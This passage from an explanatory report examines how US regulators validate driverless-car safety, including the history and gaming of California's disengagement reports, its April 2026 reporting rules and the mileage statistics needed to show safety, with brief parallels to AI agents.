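# Safety validation of driverless cars: its effect on deployment and its lessons for AI agents

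## Who decides whether a driverless car may use public roads?

A driverless car's hardware and software, together called an automated driving system, do all of the driving under stated conditions, and nobody has to watch the road. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now gives more than half a million rides a week in such cars in the United States. No single authority approved this service. A federal agency sets vehicle standards and can force recalls, while each state decides who may drive on its roads. California, where Waymo does much of its business, requires a second permit from a separate commission before a company may charge fares. City governments have the least authority, although the cars use their streets.

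This arrangement has developed piecemeal since 2012, when California's legislature first let companies test automated cars on public roads with a driver at the wheel. Since then, governments have counted how often human drivers took over, set mileage thresholds, limited the cars to certain roads and hours, required companies to submit crash reports and written safety arguments, and left much for the courts to decide.

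### What the system does, and what people still do

An automated driving system has to locate itself, recognize what is around it, predict where those things are heading, choose a path, and steer and brake along it. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from an intergovernmental body for transport policy, describes these functions and stresses that the software reaches decisions in a fundamentally different way from a person. Much of the software uses machine learning, which means engineers train it on examples instead of writing out each rule, so an inspector cannot vet it by reading it. Lars Ullrich and co-authors argue that traditional automotive safety standards are inadequate for software this opaque, according to *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, The Regulatory Review's survey of recent scholarship.

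Driver assistance differs from driverless operation in law and in engineering, though the two can feel much the same to a passenger. General Motors' Super Cruise steers and holds its speed on a freeway, but the person behind the wheel must keep watching and remains the driver. SAE International, an engineering society, defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5, and driver assistance stops at Level 2. At Level 3 the system drives and the person may look away, but must take over on request. At Level 4 the system needs no human backup within its stated conditions. Waymo's cars are Level 4, and Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues specify in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* that the cars carry riders with no human driver, either in the car or remote.

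Those stated conditions make up the operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which a system is designed to work. Waymo's operating domain in California included freeways until 11 November 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred its driverless cars from freeways that day because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

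After the ban, Waymo kept testing on freeways by putting safety drivers back in the cars, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). A safety driver, whom Waymo calls a "trained autonomous specialist", watches the system and takes over when necessary.

Driverless cars still get help from people. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises a car that is stuck. For example, a worker might look at the camera view of a confusing road closure and choose a way round it, which the car then drives by itself. Waymo's cars in California routinely use such help. They stopped for it 161,824 times between July and September 2026, about four times for every hundred rides, as Hubbard calculated in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

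When a system cannot continue safely, it should bring the car to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop. A car that loses a sensor on a suburban road might pull over to the kerb and switch on its hazard lights. A stop in the wrong place, though, is a hazard of its own, and California now has a word for it. Immobilization means that a driverless car has halted in a live traffic lane and cannot go on until a human drives it, on the spot or remotely, or somebody retrieves it. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) offers as an example the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when traffic signals went dark and Waymo cars stopped in the road. (The cars did eventually finish their trips, so it is not obvious that all of them would meet the state's own definition.)

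A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A company making a safety case for night-time taxi rides in Phoenix might claim that its cars detect pedestrians in the dark, and support the claim with track tests, simulations and road records. Waymo uses the methods in its own safety case to judge whether its system is ready, and uses its published crash statistics to check that judgment afterwards.

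### Washington regulates the car, the states regulate the driver

American law has long split the regulation of road safety into two parts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection. Under self-certification, the maker declares that a new model meets these standards and can then sell it without NHTSA's approval. The agency can later buy cars and test them. It can order a recall if it finds a breach of the standards or a safety defect, even one that breaches no standard.

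A recall of driving software usually means an update, which the company can send to its whole fleet. On 19 and 20 November 2026, Waymo filed recalls covering 4,488 vehicles, according to FutureSearch's *What will Waymo or Alphabet report as the weekly paid ride figure*, a page from a forecasting site. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

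The federal standards were written for cars with human drivers. A company can therefore certify that an ordinary car meets all of them and add its sensors and computers, without having to show NHTSA in advance that the software can drive.

The European Union, Britain and Japan use type approval instead of self-certification. A maker submits a design to an authority, which tests it or has a laboratory test it, and nobody may sell the model until the authority approves it. The EU has extended this system to automated driving and Britain is developing its own scheme, both of which provide for written safety arguments. Under self-certification, an undiscovered defect reaches the public before the regulator learns of it. Type approval can catch the defect earlier, but it also delays sound designs. Software updates complicate both systems because a company may change how its cars drive several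 times a year, after which the cars on the road differ somewhat from the version that was certified or approved.

States license drivers, require insurance and write traffic laws. An automated driving system straddles the division between vehicle and driver regulation because it is a vehicle part that does the driver's job. The International Transport Forum concludes that neither body of regulation suits it. States have filled the gap as they saw fit. The Regulatory Review contrasts California's strict testing requirements with the more permissive frameworks of Arizona and Texas.

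In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits in stages, from testing with a safety driver to commercial deployment. The California State Assembly reports that by June 2026, 36 companies held permits to test with a safety driver, down from a peak of 58, and only six had ever received a permit to test without one. A company that wants to sell rides must then apply to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi-like services. In August 2026, the commission approved Waymo's plan to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego, covering 18 counties.

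A small crash in October 2021 shows how federal and state powers overlap. A test car belonging to Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer, hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. A tiny rounding discrepancy had caused a diagnostic program to report, wrongly, an error in the car's estimated position. The driving system shut itself down, and the car struck the sign within 2.5 seconds. The state DMV pulled the company's permit. NHTSA, the federal regulator, opened its own investigation, which led to a recall of three vehicles, and accepted the company's corrected code as a sufficient remedy.

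Cities don't issue permits for driverless cars, but they have to deal with cars that block a fire engine or a bus. In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority asked the utilities commission to reject Waymo's request to run commercially throughout the city. Its letter cited emergency calls about cars that had stopped in travel lanes, some for minutes and some for hours. That August the commission nevertheless allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary and then Waymo's main rival, to run a paid service around the clock. Local officials have since gained some powers, all through state law. Emergency officials can now tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and since January 2026 a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can write a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. The notice goes to the DMV, which decides how to respond.

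Driverless trucks fall under another federal body, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which oversees commercial trucking. California banned automated vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds from its roads until April 2026.

A state's decision can also affect service in other states. The freeway ban of November 2026 applied to Waymo only in California, but within a week the company had stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. Aguilar Prieto reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) that the halt covered Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the Bay Area and Los Angeles.

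### How much driverless driving there is

Waymo is by far the largest operator in the United States. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 American cities with Waymo service at the end of October 2026, with 15 more planned, as well as expansion abroad to places including London and Tokyo. In February, Waymo served six American cities. Other counts from around the end of October give 13 areas because they group neighbouring cities differently.

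Waymo's trips doubled from 250,000 a week in April 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. In mid-November a spokesperson was still saying "over half a million", although FutureSearch estimates that the true figure is between 550,000 and 700,000. In California, the only place with official monthly data, Hubbard found about 357,000 rides a week in September, which is more than half of the national total unless that total has passed 700,000.

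Miles matter more than trips for most safety questions because they are the usual measure of exposure, the amount of activity in which harm could have occurred. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Phoenix accounts for 92 million of them, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82 million and Los Angeles for 67 million, with Austin and Atlanta well behind. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reports that the total passed 300 million by late October. By late November the fleet was adding about six million miles a week. In the third quarter, 47.9% of the California miles were driven with no rider aboard.

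Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. Waymo's November pace of six million miles a week is a lot for one company, but it amounts to roughly one in every ten thousand of those miles.

The other operators are smaller or abroad. Amazon's Zoox opened to riders in Las Vegas in 2025 with a purpose-built vehicle that has no steering wheel. Tesla began selling rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and started to remove those employees from some cars in January 2026. Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, but soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. Kodiak runs driverless trucks for an oilfield supplier in West Texas. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go said in late 2025 that it had reached 250,000 driverless rides a week, about as many as Waymo had been providing that spring. Pony.ai has also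 moved its operations to China.

### Two questions to ask of any rule

To evaluate a rule, we need to know both whether it found or prevented a dangerous failure and how much delay it caused. Looking only at safety would favor a ban, since that would prevent every driverless crash, and looking only at delay would favor a form that nobody reads.

It is hard to tell whether a rule has prevented failures or brought them to light. A prevented failure leaves no record, and a failure that came to light may have done so without the rule. In California, for example, the DMV knew about immobilized cars only from social media and news reports until it changed its reporting requirements in April 2026, according to the California State Assembly. Years of mandatory annual reports had not supplied that information.

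It is also hard to tell how much delay regulators cause, because companies hold themselves back too. Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026 by gradually admitting people from a list of tens of thousands who had signed up, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). The service didn't open to everyone in San Diego and Tampa until mid-October, and regulators shouldn't be blamed for all of that wait. Delay also affects safety, whoever causes it. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars crash less often than people do, as Waymo's own figures indicate, delay leads to some of those deaths, but if the cars are worse than the figures suggest, delay saves lives.

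The same two questions apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, code or accounts. If a firm tells an agent to settle its overdue invoices, the agent might search a mailbox, log in to the accounting system, write a script to match the payments and send the money. Like a driverless car, it acts among people who never agreed to take part in a test, it can do damage before anyone steps in, and nobody can vet it by reading its code. It also has no obvious equivalent of a mile for measuring its experience, a lane for limiting where it operates, or a kerb where it can stop safely.

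## What did counting human takeovers measure?

California first measured automated cars by how often a person had to take over from them. The state called each takeover a disengagement and, from 2014, required every company with a testing permit to report them. It dropped the requirement in April 2026 because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). That judgment is mostly right, but the reports had uses that the department overlooked, and one of their replacements has the same main weakness.

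### What companies had to file

Under California's regulations, not every takeover counted as a disengagement. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode when "a failure of the autonomous technology" was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to "take immediate manual control of the vehicle". For a car with no driver, switching off the system counted if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it.

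By 1 January each year, a company had to submit a report covering the twelve months to the end of November. For each disengagement, the report gave the type of road, whether a driver was aboard, who or what started the disengagement, and the cause, in language a non-technical reader could understand. It also listed the miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month. The regulation did not require companies to reach a particular disengagement rate.

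These reports left out many takeovers. When the DMV adopted the definition, it said it did not want reports of "each common or routine disengagement", a remark Waymo quoted in its report for 2016. Waymo's test cars switched in and out of autonomous mode many times a day, and the company put the number of switches in the many thousands. It reported 124 of them, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo itself decided which takeovers were reportable, and the public never saw the rest.

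A company can judge whether safety "required" a takeover by replaying the moment in simulation to see whether the car would have hit anything. Google, whose project later became Waymo, made a similar judgment about its first batch of takeovers, estimating that without the human there would probably have been 13 "contacts" with other vehicles or objects, according to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. The rule that replaced the old one requires companies to report failures whatever a simulation predicts, which suggests the DMV thought simulations had been reducing the number of takeovers reported.

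Several kinds of driving were also exempt from disengagement reporting. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) lists driving on private roads, in other states, in simulation, with systems below Level 3 and under a deployment permit. The exemption for deployment permits ended up mattering most. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly, but the disengagement reports covered only the miles it drove under its testing permits.

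### A decade of returns

Even the first reports, published in January 2016, were hard to compare. One company listed 1,031 disengagements, or one every two miles, while Volkswagen had one every 57 miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving cars aren’t ready yet* (2016). Tesla reported none and gave no mileage. Google's rate improved within that period from one every 785 miles to one every 5,318.

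Waymo's reported disengagement rate kept falling. The company announced 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles for 2018, half the previous year's rate. Claims Journal, an insurance publication, reported a rate of 0.076 for Waymo in 2019, with Cruise close behind. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives the latest figures, for the year to November 2025.

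| Year | Company | Miles per disengagement | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Waymo | 5,128 | 0.20 | IEEE Spectrum |
| 2017 | Waymo | 5,595 | 0.18 | Waymo |
| 2018 | Waymo | 11,017 | 0.09 | Waymo |
| 2019 | Waymo | 13,219 | 0.076 | Claims Journal |
| 2019 | Cruise | 12,221 | 0.082 | Claims Journal |
| 2024 | Nuro | 2,044 | 0.49 | Consumer Watchdog |
| 2025 | Nuro | 646 | 1.55 | Consumer Watchdog |
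| 2025 | Waymo | 19,234 | 0.052 | Consumer Watchdog |
| 2025 | Zoox | 60,682 | 0.016 | Consumer Watchdog |

In this table, Zoox looks three times as good as Waymo in 2025, with 20 disengagements in 1.2 million miles against Waymo's 174 in 3.3 million. But with only 20 events, chance alone could easily move Zoox's rate by a fifth from one year to the next.

By contrast, the disengagement rate roughly tripled at Nuro, which supplies the driving technology for a robotaxi that Uber plans to launch. Nuro's test mileage fell from 210,544 to 157,561 while its disengagements rose from 103 to 244. Consumer Watchdog publicized the increase while campaigning against Uber's ballot measure, which the group says would limit Uber's liability. Nuro's cars may have become three times worse, but the company may equally have moved to harder streets, put its software into a new vehicle, or told its drivers to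 take over sooner. The rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How the rate can fall while the car stays the same

Companies choose which human takeovers to count. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, describes earlier research covering September 2014 to November 2018, when companies reported 159,840 disengagements over 3.67 million miles, or 4.35 every 100 miles. That is more than 400 times Waymo's rate for 2018. About 147,000 of the reports came from two testers, who labelled every human takeover "operator takeover" and gave no further detail. Their cars may have been much worse than Waymo's, but they probably also counted takeovers that Waymo would have left out.

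Apple's figures look odd for the same reason. Claims Journal reported that Apple's cars averaged about one mile per disengagement in 2018 and 118 miles in 2019. Engineering alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold improvement in one year.

The DMV has described its old reporting rule in two incompatible ways. In its 2026 statement of reasons, it said companies had to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode", which would include routine ones. But the regulation required reports only of failures and safety-related takeovers, and the DMV originally explained that it had written the definition to exclude routine deactivations. Companies also applied the rule in different ways.

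A company can also change its disengagement rate by changing where it drives. Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, among hills and cable cars, while Waymo, Zoox and Aurora also tested in suburbs such as Mountain View or on freeways. Testing on freeways may not lower the rate, although people usually assume freeways are easier. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) summarizes an analysis of company reports up to 2018 that found the systems less likely to disengage on streets than on freeways.

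The takeover rate also depends on the person in the driver's seat. Khan and colleagues found that humans started 86% of the disengagements reported for 2022 and 2023, in some cases as a precaution. A nervous driver who takes over whenever a cyclist wobbles will produce a high takeover rate even in a good car, while a driver who has watched the car handle many cyclists will wait longer, sometimes too long.

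Some invented numbers show how this affects the rate. Suppose a car gets into real trouble 10 times in 100,000 miles. In the first year, a wary driver catches 9 of these and takes over another 11 times without need, so the company reports 20 disengagements. In the second year, the car gets into trouble 10 times over the same distance, but the driver has relaxed, catches only 7, and takes over needlessly 3 times, so the company reports 10. The reported rate has halved although the software is no better, and the number of dangerous moments that nobody caught has risen from 1 to 3.

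Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, make the same argument in the language of false positives and false negatives. They add that better software probably makes the second kind of error more common, because a driver with little to do pays less attention and is slower to believe that something is wrong. The evidence on the size of this effect is thin. In the early returns, drivers took over within about 0.85 seconds of an alert on average, and researchers expected that time to lengthen as trust grew. (A person who approves an AI agent's actions one after another might drift in the same way.)

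Finally, publishing the rate gives everyone a reason to lower it, and the easiest ways to do that don't improve safety. A company can pick easier roads, classify more takeovers as routine, or let drivers know that takeovers look bad. Pressure to keep the rate low also makes safety drivers worse at their job. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive and a former head of Google's project, worried that drivers would hesitate even to switch the system on in a tricky spot, "because it's a pressure".

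### Why the trend doesn't help

Waymo's rate of human takeovers fell by about three-quarters between 2016 and 2025, and that trend might still be informative even if all this is true.

Zhao and colleagues accept that such trends are real. In earlier work they fitted software reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. These models are statistical curves that describe how failures become rarer as engineers fix a program. They recommend such forecasts for planning tests but object to using them for decisions about safety. The curve reflects the general effect of past updates, and it can slope downward even if some of those updates made the car worse. This is a particular concern with machine learning, where retraining may fix one behavior and spoil another. A safety decision needs a forecast for the software now in the car, including its latest change. If that change sharply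 raised the failure rate, the model's forecast would stay the same until the next failure came surprisingly early.

To justify the extrapolation, a company would need good evidence that every update makes its car safer. Zhao and colleagues call such an argument "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible". They do accept that a well-tested forecast based on cleaned-up data could serve as a starting assumption in conservative Bayesian inference, a cautious statistical method.

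Disengagements seldom lead to crashes. A study of the 2014–2017 returns found one crash for every 178 disengagements. In *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021) examined 168 California crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself before the collision or the takeover. A disengagement came first in 41 of them, and the researchers used the companies' reports to classify the causes. Nineteen were precautions by the driver, 16 were reactions to a reckless road user, three followed an unwanted movement by the car, two were planned tests and one was the driver's own error. They classified none as the result of a fault in perception, hardware or software.

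For disengagements in general, by contrast, Song and colleagues cite a study that attributed 89% to system problems. The faults that filled the annual returns were therefore missing from the takeovers that preceded crashes, which makes the returns a poor basis for predicting those takeovers.

The finding needs some care, though. Companies wrote the descriptions themselves, and an "unwanted movement" sounds a lot like a software problem. Some of the 41 disengagements appeared in crash reports but not in the annual returns. More importantly, safety drivers are there to keep faults from causing crashes. If they do this well, faults will be rare in the crash data however dangerous they are, and could cause crashes once the driver is gone.

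### What the reports were good for

In early 2020, California's disengagement reports were still the only standardized measure of self-driving technology available to the American public, as Claims Journal pointed out. Arizona and Florida had become testing hubs partly because they required no such disclosure. Because of California's rule, anyone could learn that 62 companies had to report for 2019, that together they had driven nearly 2.9 million autonomous miles, and what each thought had gone wrong. Consumer Watchdog called the crash and disengagement reports "a window into the state of self-driving technology" in 2018, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. Despite their criticism, Zhao and colleagues regard many disengagements as near misses, and studying near misses is one of the best ways to find a flaw before it hurts someone.

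The descriptions of takeovers were more useful than the rate because they showed where the technology struggled, which mileage figures and crash counts could not. Khan and colleagues sorted the descriptions for 2022 and 2023 by cause, with help from AI language models. The largest group, about 24%, involved prediction errors, in which the car misjudged what another road user would do. Planning accounted for 21%, perception and general system problems for 17% each, control for 11%, and localization (the car's estimate of its own position) for 9%. Ward's analysis of the 2023 reports also found that prediction was a common problem. More than half of the reports fell into one cluster of 3,566, and in 1,926 of those a wrong prediction had led to a poor choice of path.

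The reports also gave much less detail than they could have. Ward found only 312 different descriptions among 6,584 reports, because each company reused its own templates. Khan and colleagues found distinct descriptions in 4% of the reports they studied, and warn that their categories mostly capture what the system did badly, not the root cause. Another team tried to turn the reports into virtual test scenarios, but many contained too little detail to reconstruct what had happened.

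California should have supplied a list of standard causes, but companies could still have explained their disengagements better without one. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specializes in automated vehicles, told Claims Journal that some of the industry's complaints about the reports were valid and others "come across as disingenuous", since the companies were not adequately explaining their own disengagements.

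### The leaders turn against the count

Waymo cited the metric as a sign of progress while it was far ahead, then rejected it as its lead was disappearing. Waymo's *Accelerating pace of learning* (2017) offered the disengagement report as one indication of the company's progress. When Waymo announced its 2018 rate, it wrote that a lower rate "shows that our cars are getting better" at handling varied situations, though it also stressed that other data mattered. A year later, Cruise had nearly caught up, and Waymo said on Twitter that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its system or distinguish that system from others. The timing doesn't make the criticism wrong.

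Cruise objected to the disengagement rate even though it had just improved its own figure by 134%. Its founder, Kyle Vogt, called the idea that disengagements signal readiness for commercial service "a myth" and suggested reviewing large amounts of raw video instead. Aurora also disliked the incentive the rate created. But it was moving its testing into simulation and had driven only 13,429 autonomous miles on public roads in 2019, so it would never have looked good in a ranking by road miles and takeovers.

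All three companies stood to gain or lose a great deal of money depending on how investors and regulators judged their readiness. Some analysts valued Waymo at more than $100 billion at the time, and Cruise's chief executive spoke of a trillion-dollar American market. But academics who weren't selling robotaxis reached much the same conclusion about the takeover rate. The companies' case was weaker on disclosure, because they could have answered many of their own complaints by writing better descriptions.

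While California was rewriting its rules, the industry collectively opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records that commenters asked for reports of system failures instead, arguing that the old approach risked burdensome overreporting of routine events, and the department eventually agreed.

### What replaced it in April 2026

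The new rules were approved on 28 April 2026, the day the California DMV published *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The testing rules, set out in the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, replace the annual disengagement report with four monthly reports. Companies had to begin these reports 120 days after the rules took effect, in late August at the earliest, so there is little experience with them yet.

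The most valuable of the four may be the requirement that companies now report vehicle miles traveled during commercial deployment as well as testing. The DMV can therefore calculate rates for the cars that carry the public, which the old reports left out.

Immobilization reports cover cars that get stuck in a live lane, a failure that counting takeovers was badly suited to detect because a driverless car has nobody at the wheel to take over. For each stuck car, the company has to report the time and place, how many minutes passed before a human drove it, and how it was moved. The company must also disclose whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle, standing on rail tracks, or stuck within 50 meters of another of the company's cars. These details bear directly on the harm to everyone else on the road. However, a long stop doesn't count if the car ends it by driving off by itself,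 so the reports may exclude some of the 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that Waymo's cars made during the San Francisco power cut.

A company must report hard braking when the system slows the car by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph), braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Braking at that rate is about half the force of gravity, enough to throw a passenger against the seat belt. Whether an event qualifies can be determined from the car's instruments, so the count doesn't depend on a driver's nerves or a manager's leniency. The company must also name the object that triggered the braking, or select "no recognized object". That option could reveal cars that brake for nothing, which is a known hazard. Of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, 58% were rear-end collisions,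 and Cruise had to recall its software after its cars braked inappropriately.

The braking report also has limits. It applies only to testing and excludes the slower city streets where robotaxis do much of their driving. Hard braking is sometimes the right response, as when a child runs into the road. A company trying to minimize its count of hard-braking events could make its cars less likely to brake, which would be worse than anything the disengagement rate encouraged.

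The report on system failures directly replaces the old count. During testing with a safety driver, a company must list each takeover prompted by a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably, including cases where its performance is "degraded or inhibited". Companies no longer list precautionary takeovers. Each entry must give a time, coordinates, a cause from a standard list and a plain description. Researchers should therefore be able to compare companies and map where failures cluster, neither of which the old templates allowed.

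But the company still makes the first judgment about what counts as a malfunction, as it did under the old definition. For example, a car whose sensors and software are all working as designed might wrongly predict that a cyclist will stop, and the safety driver might brake. A company that read the rule strictly would report this as degraded performance, but it could also read the rule loosely and call the braking a precaution. Companies have a reason to read it loosely, because applicants for a driverless testing permit must now submit the past year's failures. Bad predictions were the largest single category in the old reports, and whether companies keep reporting them depends on how the DMV enforces the new definition.

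## How many miles would show that a driverless car is safe?

Takeovers measure danger only indirectly. A regulator could instead count the harm itself and wait until a car has driven far enough without hurting anyone. The rarer the harm, the more miles this takes. For deaths, no company could drive enough miles before opening to the public. California's 2026 permits require much less, starting at 50,000 miles for an ordinary car.

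### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a car has the same small chance F of a fatal crash in every mile, regardless of what happened in earlier miles. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−Fn) when F is small.

Suppose the car has driven n miles with no deaths. The chance of such a record is e^(−Fn), which falls as F rises. The 95% upper bound on F is the rate at which this chance is 5%. Solving e^(−Fn) = 0.05 gives Fn = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

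A car with a million clean miles therefore has an upper bound of three events per million miles. Its true rate may be far lower. The bound means only that a car with a worse rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a good record. (The same sum works for an AI agent, with tasks in place of miles.)

Treating miles as independent is a simplification, because the cars in a fleet share software and one unusual situation can affect many of them on the same day. For example, the San Francisco power cut caused multiple Waymo cars to stop.

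### RAND's mileage figures

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organization RAND, applied this rule to American roads. Human driving led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the required distance, about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover it. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

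The answer changes with the confidence required. At 99% it rises to about 420 million miles, and at 50%, a level that carmakers sometimes use for components, it falls to about 64 million. It changes much more with the kind of harm, since injuries and minor crashes are far more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock also worked out two harder problems, both at 95% confidence:

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
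|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than the human rate, given a clean record | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A car 20% safer than human drivers really is safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is 32 times the first because estimating the death rate takes much more data than putting a bound on it. For the bound, a car has to drive far enough that a human-level driver would probably have had a death, which means a distance with three expected deaths. An estimate needs enough deaths to average out luck. If the expected number of deaths is x, the actual count typically differs from it by about √x, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96/√x as a share of the total. A 20% margin takes 96 deaths, and a 10% margin would take four times as many.

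The mileage in the third row is larger still because the two death rates are so close. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would have about 124 deaths and the safer car about 99. Over a shorter distance, chance can easily hide the difference, and even at 11 billion miles the test has only an 80% chance of detecting it. For a car 5% safer than human drivers, the test would need 215 billion miles.

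The clean-record test would also fail many safe cars, so failing it is weak evidence that a car is dangerous. A car exactly as safe as a human driver has only a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. A car 20% safer has about a 9% chance, and even one ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time.

Kalra and Paddock consider their figures optimistic because they treat the human rate as known and fixed. But the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries and minor crashes go unreported. The national rate also includes motorcycles and heavy trucks, so it isn't quite the right comparison for a taxi on city streets.

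Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not "drive their way to safety", which was true of their hypothetical fleet of a hundred cars. Fleets have since grown, and at its November 2026 pace Waymo covers 275 million miles in less than a year, but 8.8 billion miles would still take it 28 years. Waymo also accumulated its driverless miles on public streets, largely while running a taxi service, so they came too late to inform the decision to let the service start. Kalra and Paddock had anticipated this problem and recommended pilot schemes, with rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

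The 3/n rule applies only when there have been no deaths. After one death, the 3 becomes about 4.7. After two, it becomes about 6.3, which would raise the miles needed from 275 million to nearly 580 million. By the California State Assembly's count in June 2026, companies had reported two deaths to the federal regulator since 2021.

### Starting with some confidence

These calculations leave out what a company learned before its first mile on the road. By then it has usually analyzed its design, run track tests and checked its backup systems, and that evidence should count for something. Zhao and colleagues developed a way to include it, called conservative Bayesian inference.

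In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then updates it with the road record. When deaths are very rare, the record says little and the answer depends heavily on the shape of the prior. Nobody can justify that whole shape. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the assessor for just two statements about the unknown death rate per mile, X:

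- Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ. The assessor is θ confident that the car meets an engineering goal, ε.
- Pr(X ≥ p_l) = 1. The rate can't be lower than some floor p_l, because even a perfect driving system can suffer a burst tyre.

Infinitely many priors fit these two statements. Suppose the company wants to claim that X is no higher than some limit p, such as the human rate. The theorem finds the prior that gives this claim the least support, and it turns out to be very simple. It puts probability θ on a single rate x₁, which is no higher than ε, and the remaining 1 − θ on a single rate x₃ above ε. After k deaths in n miles, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

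θL(x₁) / [θL(x₁) + (1 − θ)L(x₃)], where L(x) = xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

L(x) is the probability of the observed record if the true rate is x. The result holds only when the company's claimed rate, p, is higher than its engineering goal, ε. Otherwise, the guaranteed confidence is zero however far the car drives, because the assessor said nothing about rates that low.

If there are no deaths, the worst case is that a good car only just meets the goal (x₁ = ε) and a bad car only just misses the claim (x₃ = p), because these two cars are the hardest to tell apart using a clean record. The odds in favor of the claim start at θ to 1 − θ, and n clean miles multiply them by about e^((p − ε)n).

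In their main example, the engineering goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, but the claim is only that it is at least as safe. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets this goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the clean record has to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who is only 10% confident starts at 1 to 9 and needs the record to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. RAND's figure of 275 million lies between the two.

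Prior evidence can cut the required mileage by three-quarters, but only for someone who is already 90% sure, before the car has driven on a public road, that it is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence might come from a simple backup system, separate from the machine learning, that can bring the car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. They would also look at how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be sound. Driverless cars don't yet have much history of that kind, and a regulator who accepted a company's own 90% figure without checking it would be assuming most of what the test was meant to show.

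The method is also very sensitive to the first death. At the same 90% confidence, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Under the classical approach, it raises the requirement from 275 million to about 435 million. The jump is so large because the worst prior now places the good car at the floor p_l, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death per million billion miles. A car that safe would almost never have had a death. If the floor were a thousand times higher, the requirement would drop to about 920 million miles, so the result depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure with any precision. I would trust the method to show how many test miles a prior belief can replace, but not to set a pass mark.

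### California's mileage thresholds

Until April 2026, California had no mileage steps between its permits. The California DMV's new testing regulation and its new deployment regulation set these minimums:

| Permit | Ordinary cars | Low-speed vehicles | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
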